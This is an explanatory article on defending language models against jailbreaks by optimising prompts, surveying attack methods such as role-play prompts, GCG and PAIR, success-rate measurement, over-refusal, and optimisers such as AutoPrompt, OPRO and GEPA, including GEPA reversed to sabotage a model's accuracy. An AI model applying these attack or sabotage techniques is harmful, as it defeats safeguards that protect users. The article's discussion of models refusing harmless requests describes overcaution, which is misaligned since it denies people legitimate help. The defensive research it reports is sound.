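# Prompt optimisation as a defence against jailbreaks

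## What is a jailbreak, and what can a defender change in the prompt?

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where it means getting round the manufacturer's restrictions on a device. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces that use to the first iPhone in 2007. An attacker can jailbreak a language model by typing a message, without any special tool.

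Some defences change the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers, and leave the model itself unchanged. The operator, who runs the model for others to use, adds a defensive prompt to the user's input, made of text or numerical vectors, so that the model refuses harmful requests. In prompt optimisation, a program searches for the prompt that scores best on a stated measure, whereas previously a person would have written one.

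### How a chat model's input fits together

Language models, including chat models, produce text by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* describes how chat software turns a list of messages into one such sequence. Each message has a role. The system message, or system prompt, usually comes first and contains instructions for how the model should behave. User messages hold what the person typed, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. Control tokens mark the boundaries between messages, in a pattern called the conversation template. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

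The operator's rules and the attacker's words reach the model in the same stream of tokens. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command that OpenAI wants its models to follow, covering instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But control tokens only mark who wrote each part, so training has to teach the model whose instructions take priority.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) assumes that an attacker cannot change the system prompt or the special formatting tokens and must keep the input within a maximum length. The attacker can change anything else. A defensive prompt is part of the protected text, even when it is right next to the user's text.

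### Why a reworded request can still get an answer

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call what the model learns to avoid "restricted behaviours". Most are harmful, such as aiding a crime or creating misinformation, but they also include leaking personal information. Each developer decides what to restrict. For example, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists harm minimisation among the five values that organise its guidance.

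Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who starts from a request P that the model refuses and submits a modified version P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. It is not obvious why this should work, since the attacker wants the same thing in both cases. Wei and colleagues offer two explanations.

Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far. The model may then comply, because safety does not always outweigh the other two aims. To check this, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in one such prompt, and the restricted answers disappeared for every request in their dataset.

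The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format or encoding without having learned to refuse harmful requests written that way.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests that Wei and colleagues tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own safety tests. This is good evidence that the ideas help attackers, but somewhat weaker evidence that they correctly describe what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described them as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the second idea and holds that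 safety training uses relatively little data and tends to overfit to its patterns.

The success rates are also out of date. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found in pilot runs that attacks on the strongest closed models almost never worked, which they attributed to the providers' extensive internal safety mechanisms. Models slightly behind the frontier were much more vulnerable. With 36 tries per request, the best attack in their main experiment got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 98 of 100 requests and from Claude Sonnet 4 on 60.

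Attackers find their rewordings in three main ways:

- People write role-play prompts by hand, asking the model to answer as a character without its usual restrictions.
- Gradient search, of which Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard example, uses the internal calculations of an open model to find a string of tokens that makes compliance more likely.
- In methods such as Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a second language model drafts a prompt and revises it in the light of the target's replies.

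### Where a defence can act

Luo and Han divide the defender's options into six stages: training the model, guarding the input, modifying the input, intervening during the model's computation, refining the output, and guarding the output. A guard, or filter, either passes a message or blocks it. Retraining changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With a defensive prompt, the request still reaches the model, the weights stay fixed, and any refusal comes from the model itself.

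Within the prompt, a defender has five places to work.

| Place | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Adds instructions ahead of the conversation |
| Prefix | Puts a string directly before the user's text |
| Suffix | Puts a string directly after the user's text |
| Prompt rewriting | Replaces the user's text with an improved version before the model sees it |
| Learned vectors | Supplies vectors in place of words, at the input or at a layer inside the model |

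A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, though an optimiser may choose a string that looks like nonsense. A soft prompt consists of vectors supplied directly to the model, which need not correspond to any words. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a vector between two of the model's layers. This vector enters during the model's computation and isn't part of the input, but it serves the same purpose as a prompt and the model's weights stay frozen.

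A defence can also be either static, adding the same thing to every input, or input-dependent, varying with what the user wrote. Prompt rewriting is necessarily input-dependent.

Papers label these defences differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists system prompts among the defences that alter the model, whereas Zhou and colleagues count them as guardrails around it. Obidov and colleagues use "prompt-level" broadly enough to include some filters. Classifying a method by what it changes is usually safer than relying on its label.

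The main attraction of changing the prompt is that it is cheaper than retraining the model. Obidov and colleagues also warn that retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general ability as it learns to be safe. Zhou and colleagues optimised a suffix in a few hours, and it adds 20 tokens to each input.

### What each side knows

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights and gradients. Some services offer an intermediate level of access by revealing the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, along with its outputs. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks with that kind of access separately.

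Obidov and colleagues assume that the defender is a developer or operator with full access to the model, which their method needs because it reads and changes the model's internal state. A firm that rents a closed model from another company lacks this access. It can search for a prompt using only the model's outputs, or it can optimise one on an open surrogate model and hope that it also works on the closed model. Zhou and colleagues did the latter, optimising their suffix on Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and then testing it on GPT-4.

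Papers differ in what they assume about the attacker. Wei and colleagues give the attacker only a chat window, and Luo and Han also require the attack to fit in a single message. Obidov and colleagues, by contrast, allow an attacker who knows the model's weights. It also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence, because an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. Chao and colleagues note that reusing prompts found on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

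### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer. For n attempts,

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n,

where each c is 1 if a judge, usually another model, finds the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose an attacker tries 100 harmful requests once each. Without a defence, the model gives 50 harmful answers, so the attack success rate is 50%. A defensive prompt reduces this to 6%. Papers report such a fall either as 44 percentage points or as 88% of the original rate. With so few attempts, the 6% is rather uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 12%.

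Zhou and colleagues report these numbers for PAIR against GPT-4, before and after adding their suffix, with a model called Llama Guard as judge. Chao and colleagues, using a different judge, report a rate of 34% rather than 50% for PAIR against undefended GPT-4. Such gaps can arise from differences in the requests, the judge and the number of tries.

Three collections of harmful requests recur: AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is the oldest and contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. It has known weaknesses, including duplicates. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for each of 20 AdvBench items and found answers to half of them. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, 55 of them new and the rest drawn from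 earlier sets. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ran its experiments on the same 100. HarmBench has 400 text behaviours and another 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues, who built it, count an attempt as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote does not run, because they want to measure safety separately from skill.

Judges make mistakes, and different judges make different ones. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. A simple phrase-matching rule agreed with the humans 56% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each agreed just over 90% of the time. Llama Guard reached 72% and missed 61% of the harmful answers. This makes the gap between the 50% and 34% above harder to explain, because the higher figure comes from the judge that tends to miss harmful answers.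 Presumably something besides the judge differed between the two tests. The ranking of judges also varies between studies. HarmBench's own judge came fourth of six in Chao and colleagues' comparison, at 78%, but first of four when Luo and Han checked judges against labels of their own.

The reported success rate of a jailbreak depends heavily on the number of tries and how they are counted. Some papers average over all attempts, while others count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Luo and Han used the second method and included plain harmful requests with no disguise. On Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training, these succeeded for 58% of requests with 5 tries each and for 98% with 80. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generates could also shift the success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work. A difference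 of a few points between two papers therefore means little, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

### Measuring what the defence costs

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score, but it would be useless. Any report of a defence therefore also needs at least one measure of how well the model handles harmless requests.

Two common benchmarks test general ability. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations on a ten-point scale, and MMLU measures the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model that refuses everything would fail both. But few of the requests in either benchmark look dangerous, so a defence could barely change the scores and still make the model refuse a novelist who asks about poisons. Refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal.

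The benign pass rate is meant to detect this. Obidov and colleagues define it as the percentage of challenging harmless prompts that the model answers correctly and helpfully. In one, a student who "bombed" a test wants help apologising to the professor. JailbreakBench similarly pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a plan to run a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that misused donations. Chao and colleagues flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless set, a lenient limit that would allow a defence to refuse 89 of the 100 requests. Some refusals may also not be caused by the defence, since Llama 2 refused more than 60% of these requests without one, so the more useful measure is the change in refusal rate from the undefended model.

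## How did the wording of a prompt become something a machine searches for?

In 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding one fixed sentence to a prompt could multiply a language model's score on arithmetic problems. They chose the sentence by hand after comparing sixteen candidates. Other researchers had already written programs that used a model's gradients to search for prompts. Later programs used only the model's outputs, or had a second language model suggest the wording.

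### One sentence for many tasks

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The original prompts contained worked examples, and somebody had to write new ones for each kind of problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step" and called this version zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples.

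The method calls the model twice. In the first call, the software places the sentence after the question, where the answer should begin, and the model continues with its reasoning. The second call contains everything so far plus a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number that a program can check.

Kojima and colleagues tested this on 12 sets of questions, mostly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on six of them was as follows.

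| Task | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (harder school mathematics) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| AddSub (easy sums) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The sentence helped with problems that take several steps, but made little difference or did slight harm elsewhere. Small models did not benefit. The effect was not limited to one model, since Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM also improved, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith. Eight worked examples still worked better than the sentence, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith.

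Some of the gains come partly from the closing phrase. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. But 12.8% is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. With the plainer closing phrase "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without the sentence and 87.8% with it, so the gain shrank by more than half. The MultiArith result barely changed under the same check.

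The exact wording also mattered. On MultiArith, "Let's think about this logically" reached 74.5% accuracy and "Let's think" only 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both about the same as adding nothing.

The sentence has since lost much of its use. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that newer models write out steps without being told to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the study's 36 models scored only 2.7 points higher with a chain-of-thought prompt than when it was asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to. Writing out the reasoning evidently still helps, but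 the model often does it without the prompt.

Kojima and colleagues found that one fixed string, whatever the question, changed a model's behaviour across quite different tasks. This matters to defenders because a static defensive prompt depends on the same effect. Kojima and colleagues left open how to create better strings automatically.

### Searching with gradients

Programs were already choosing prompts for an older type of model, which fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, wanted to measure how many facts such a model had stored. A badly worded prompt can fail to retrieve a fact the model has stored, so they gathered alternative phrasings by mining text and by paraphrasing, and combined the answers. This raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%.

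*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the prompt token by token. It adds the same few "trigger" tokens to every input and changes them one at a time to make the model more likely to fill the blank correctly. Running the model on every possible token at every position would take far too long, so AutoPrompt first uses the gradient to shortlist candidates.

The gradient g at a position measures how the log-probability of the right answer would change if the vector there moved slightly. Suppose the current token has the vector e_old and a possible replacement w has the vector e_w. The swap would change the log-probability by roughly

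(e_w − e_old) · g.

The e_old part is the same for every replacement, so ranking the vocabulary requires only e_w · g. This takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model. AutoPrompt then runs the model with each of the highest-ranked tokens, between 10 and 100 in the experiments, and keeps the best. The extra runs are necessary because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is rarely a small change.

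Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt by having RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. RoBERTa got 85.2% right with a prompt the researchers had written and 91.4% with the one AutoPrompt found. Retraining the model's weights for the task gave 96.7%. AutoPrompt's trigger tokens were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which few people would have thought of. On the fact-recall test, AutoPrompt reached 43.3%, against 34.1% for the best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues' method.

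AutoPrompt needs labelled examples, and on two further tasks its prompts did little better than chance. It can also get stuck because it takes the best available swap at each step. Shin and colleagues adapted the search from a method that Eric Wallace and others published in 2019 for attacking language models. Gradient search over tokens therefore began as an attack, and GCG, now the standard gradient-based jailbreak, uses the same kind of search.

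AutoPrompt must produce a prompt made of real tokens. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) dropped that requirement. Its method, prompt tuning, places a block of new vectors in front of the input and adjusts them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. If the input has n tokens, the prompt has p vectors, and each vector has e numbers, the model receives a (p + n) × e table of numbers. Training changes only the first p rows.

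The result is a soft prompt, which is tiny compared with the model. The largest version of Google's T5 model has 11 billion weights, while a five-vector prompt for it has 20,480 numbers. With that version, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but it did worse than retraining with smaller versions. The largest version also did well with a prompt of one vector, whereas most of the others needed more.

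A soft prompt may carry over to new material better than a retrained model does. Lester and colleagues trained one of each on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on six other question sets. On questions about textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the retrained model 54.3. The soft prompt was slightly ahead on three of the other sets and slightly behind on two. Lester and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less opportunity to memorise quirks of the training data.

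The drawback is that nobody can read a soft prompt. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real words closest to each learned vector, they found clusters of related words, such as several forms of "technology", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. An operator who uses a soft prompt as a defence can judge it only by testing, because it has no readable instructions.

### Searching with outputs only

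Companies that rent out access to a model usually don't reveal its gradients. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) searched for a soft prompt without them by scoring candidates and using the scores to choose the next ones. This method works badly when there are many numbers to set. Each of RoBERTa's vectors has 1,024 numbers, so a prompt of 50 vectors has 51,200.

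Black-Box Tuning therefore searches over a much shorter vector z, with 500 numbers, and computes the full prompt p from it:

p = Az + p₀.

Here p₀ is a starting prompt, usually the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. A is a table of 51,200 × 500 random numbers, which the program draws once and keeps fixed. Multiplying z by A spreads each change in z across the whole prompt. The search can reach only prompts of this form, a small fraction of all possible prompts, so it works only if some of them are good. Earlier research gave some reason to expect this. Researchers had adjusted RoBERTa's weights through a similar random projection of a few hundred numbers and obtained 90% of the performance of full retraining.

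Sun and colleagues searched over z using an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It maintains a bell-shaped distribution of possible z vectors. In each round it draws 20 candidates, gets a score for the prompt each one produces, and shifts the distribution towards those that did well. The default budget of 8,000 calls to the model allows 400 rounds.

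A toy example shows the arithmetic. Let the prompt have four numbers and z only two, with p₀ = (1, 0, 2, −1). Let A turn z = (a, b) into

(0.5a − 0.2b, 0.1a + 0.4b, −0.3a + 0.6b, 0.2a + 0.1b).

Suppose that one round draws three candidates and the model's answers give these errors:

| z | p = Az + p₀ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.1, 1.7, −0.8) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.4, 2.6, −0.9) | 0.6 |
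| (1, 1) | (1.3, 0.5, 2.3, −0.7) | 0.4 |

The second and third candidates did best, so a simple version of the algorithm would centre the next round on their average, (0.5, 1). CMA-ES also gives more weight to the better of the two and adjusts the width and shape of the sampling distribution. It needs no information about how the model turned p into an answer.

Sun and colleagues report that, with 16 training examples per category, Black-Box Tuning averaged 83.9% over seven tasks, higher than the gradient-based methods. That version began some of the tasks with a prompt already trained on a related dataset. Without those pre-trained prompts, it averaged 73.0%, which is better than ordinary prompt tuning (63.5%) but worse than retraining the whole model (78.9%). It is surprising that a search without gradients can beat one with them, and Sun and colleagues suspect that this happens because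 gradient descent fits a very small training set too closely.

"Black-box" is a somewhat loose description, because the service must accept vectors as input and return the model's numerical scores for possible answer words. A service that exchanges only text does neither. The search needs the scores because a count of right and wrong answers gave it too little information.

Black-Box Tuning is easy to confuse with black-box prompt optimisation (BPO), which trains a separate model to rewrite each user's request in ordinary words. Black-Box Tuning instead produces one set of vectors per task and adds it to every input.

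### Letting a language model suggest the wording

A language model can suggest prompts that people can read. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used one in a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). (They are a different group from Zhou, Li and Wang, who optimised the 20-token defensive suffix.) APE shows the model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks what the instruction might have been. It collects about 50 suggestions, tests each on a sample of training examples, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on more examples. The aim is to find the instruction

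ρ* = argmax over ρ of the average of f(ρ, Q, A),

where Q is an input, A is the desired output, and f is a score that the user of the method chooses. On 24 simple language tasks, the instructions that APE selected did as well as human-written ones or better. Asking the model for variations on the best suggestions added little.

Zhou and colleagues also used APE to take up the question that Kojima and colleagues had left open. They had a model answer questions with Kojima's sentence, "Let's think step by step", and kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. They then searched for an opening, beginning with "Let's", that made this reasoning most probable. The best one began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and then mentioned being sure of the right answer. With it, the model scored 82.0% on MultiArith, about three points more than with Kojima's sentence, and 43.0% on GSM8K,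 about two points more.

The improvement did not carry over to every model. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both sentences on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, a later Google model. Kojima's sentence scored 71.8% and APE's scored 58.8%. On text-bison, another Google model, APE's scored 65.6% and Kojima's 64.4%. Likewise, a prompt that a defender optimises on a surrogate model may not work as well on the model it is meant to protect.

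In Yang and colleagues' method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), a language model suggests new instructions. At each step it receives a meta-prompt containing the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, listed from worst to best, along with three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that would score higher. The model makes eight suggestions. OPRO tests them on a small set of training problems and adds the best to the list for the next step. Yang and colleagues ran this for up to 200 steps.

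On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60%. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2% on the training problems. At step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set. Another run found "Break this down", which scored 79.9%, so the instruction didn't need to remind the model to go step by step. Gains on text-bison were smaller, and the best instruction scored 68.5%. The model that suggests instructions also needs to be capable. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which repeated the method with Llama 2 models and Gemini Pro, reports limitations when small models do the optimising.

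Similar instructions can score very differently. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% and Kojima's sentence scored 71.8%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. A person could hardly have predicted this, which is a good argument for searching and a reason to be cautious about explaining why a winning prompt won.

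Chance also affects which prompt wins. OPRO scored its GSM8K candidates on 3.5% of the training set, or about 260 problems. At an accuracy near 78%, the standard error on that sample is about 2.6 points, and a full run tests up to 1,600 instructions, so the top score will often be partly luck. Yang and colleagues tested the leading instructions on all 1,319 test problems, which is a much better check, but they reported whichever did best on that test, which inflates the result slightly. Luck could easily account for gaps of one or two points between winning prompts, but not for a lead of eight points over Kojima's sentence.

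### Learning from failures in words

In OPRO, the model that suggests instructions receives the score of each earlier instruction but no information about what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that also supplies the failures. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training problems. A language model then reads the prompt, the resulting reasoning and answers, the scores, and any written feedback, such as an error message from a piece of code. It uses these to identify what went wrong and write a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same problems, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

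Keeping a pool of prompts helps GEPA explore different ideas, whereas always revising the best prompt so far could use the whole budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA records which prompts do best on each validation problem, and keeps any prompt that leads on at least one, unless another prompt is at least as good on every problem and better on some. Suppose that prompt A is the only one to solve problems 1, 2 and 3, and prompt B is the only one to solve problem 4. B is worse overall, but it stays in the pool, and GEPA chooses it for revision a quarter of the time. On four tasks, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best one.

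Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two rivals. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimiser that proposes instructions and worked examples and uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for deciding what to try next, to choose among them. These are four of the six tasks, and the average over all six, for the open model Qwen3 8B:

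| Task | No optimisation | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of six | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

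GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each task, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. In the conference version, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by at most 19. The evidence that GEPA needs fewer trials is strong, but the evidence that it produces a better system is more mixed. GRPO won on AIME, and on IFBench it left the model slightly worse than it started, which makes it a weak baseline there. They also report a lead over MIPROv2 of more than 10 points, but that applies to individual tasks, and the average lead is about 7. Their example is a 12-point gap on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to fewer than four of them.

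Unlike APE's sentence, GEPA's prompts transferred well to another model. Those optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. This may be because GEPA's prompts explain the task in detail, and any capable model can use an explanation. The effect of a short phrase may depend more on how a particular model responds to it.

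Later work disagrees about what these long prompts contain. *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, argues that they contain real strategies rather than leaked answers, because a revision is kept only if it also helps on problems the revising model has not seen. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on two successive batches of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and included details specific to individual tasks. What GEPA had learned from the first batch hurt performance on later tasks. Both papers can be right, since a revision that helps on unseen problems of the same kind may not help on problems of a different kind.

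Testing prompts carefully also uses up many of the scored answers available to a search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gave GEPA 1,000 scored answers per run, which allowed about 40 rounds of reflection with 16 validation problems but only three to five with 256. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries to ease this trade-off with variants of GEPA that run 20 full validations instead of 30. Between them, the variants had the best result on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

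### A defence needs a different score

Researchers built all of these methods to make models more accurate, not to stop jailbreaks, and a prompt that improves arithmetic won't necessarily make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request. But the search procedures don't depend on what the score measures. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's score, so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, although the prompt still described the task correctly.

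A defender can therefore keep the search and replace the score. Which search is possible depends on access to the model.

| Method | What it finds | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Tokens, often unreadable | Gradients |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors | Gradients |
| Black-Box Tuning | Vectors | Vector input and numerical scores |
| OPRO, GEPA | Readable text | Text output |

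APE's usual score also needs only text output, though its search for a reasoning sentence used the probabilities the model assigned to the text.

Choosing the new score is difficult. Zhou and colleagues ran APE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. When they scored instructions only on whether the answers were true, APE found some that led the model to reply "No comment". Such replies are never false, but they are useless. A search for a defensive prompt would have the same flaw if it counted only refused jailbreaks.

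The score therefore needs a second part that rewards helpful answers to harmless requests. A simple version is

score = R + λH,

where R is the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refuses, H is the share of harmless requests that it answers properly, and λ is the weight that the defender gives to helpfulness. Suppose one prompt makes the model refuse everything, so that R = 1 and H = 0. Another gives R = 0.90 and H = 0.95. With λ = 1, the second prompt wins by 1.85 to 1. With λ = 0.1, it scores 0.995, and the search would choose the prompt that refuses everything.

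Both parts are also harder to measure than accuracy in arithmetic. A program can check a number against the right answer, but deciding whether a reply is harmful requires a judge, and the search can favour prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. Attackers can also write new requests when old ones fail, whereas mathematics problems stay the same however good the prompt becomes.

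## Do written instructions to be careful, or to reason first, stop jailbreaks?

A person can write a defensive prompt in a few minutes, so optimising one is worthwhile only if the result works better. On some models a handwritten prompt is hard to beat, because a short one reduced the attack success rate from about 66% to under 4%. The same prompt helped much less on others. Telling a model to reason without telling it what to reason about can even make its answers more harmful.

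### Reasoning with no mention of safety

Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" mainly on arithmetic and logic. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it on harmful questions and stereotypes, using three successive versions of GPT-3. They had a model write 200 explicit requests for help with harmful behaviour, such as bullying, and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of answers that discouraged the behaviour.

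| Model | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% |

The average fall was 19.4 percentage points, but nearly all of it came from text-davinci-003, the only version that discouraged most of these requests to begin with. To test for stereotypes, Shaikh and colleagues used three sets of questions that can't be answered from the information given, so the right answer is always "unknown". Adding the sentence made the models choose that answer 8.8 points less often on average. text-davinci-002 fell the most, by about 18 points, while text-davinci-003 rose by about two.

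Shaikh and colleagues suspect that asking a model to "think" bypasses its safety training. One possible reason is that the request comes where the answer should begin, so the model continues as if it had already started answering. That would be an example of competing objectives. The reasoning itself gave little protection. In a sample of answers that had turned harmful, 13% of the answers to harmful questions began with a reservation, but the model generally went on to help anyway.

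Reasoning worked better when Shaikh and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to treat all groups equally and to choose "unknown" when it lacked information. The paragraph raised the share of unbiased answers text-davinci-003 gave when it reasoned from between 52% and 88% to between 95% and 99%. Even with the paragraph, the older text-davinci-002 did about 12 points worse when it reasoned than when it answered directly. The test was easy because the instruction nearly gives away the right answer, and Shaikh and colleagues did not try a similar instruction on the harmful questions.

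### Reminding the model to be responsible

Self-reminders are instructions placed before and after the user's text. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. Their text before the request tells ChatGPT to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content and answer responsibly, and the text after it repeats most of this. Many jailbreaks tell the model to enter an unrestricted "mode", and the reminder is meant to establish a responsible one first.

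Xie and colleagues combined 58 published jailbreak prompts with ten harmful instructions and ran the resulting 580 attempts five times. The attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4, and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2. On Vicuna it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. The starting rate for ChatGPT is higher than a random selection of published prompts would give, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked on it more than 20% of the time.

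The reminder worked best with text both before and after the request, less well with only the text before, and worst with only the text after. When the aim was to extract people's email addresses, the reminder reduced the success rate of a simple jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%, but that of a multi-step jailbreak only from 93.2% to 80.0%. It did little harm to performance on ordinary language tasks, though accuracy fell by about four points on one that offers "neutral" as an answer, apparently because ChatGPT became more cautious.

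Xie and colleagues also tried to improve their own wording. ChatGPT wrote five new reminders, and GPT-4 then revised the candidates using results from a separate set of jailbreaks. Every version reduced the attack success rate, and Xie and colleagues report a particularly large reduction with the optimised one.

### Showing the model refusals

Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this to encourage refusals in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. (This is a different group from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt.) The operator places one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message, as if they were earlier turns in the conversation.

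To explain why so few examples might be enough, Wei, Wang and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a harmful model H and a safe model S:

P = λH + (1 − λ)S,

where λ is the weight of the harmful part. A refusal is more likely to come from S than from H. If it is at least e^Δ times more likely, then k refusals in the prompt reduce the odds of the harmful part to at most

(λ / (1 − λ)) × e^(−kΔ).

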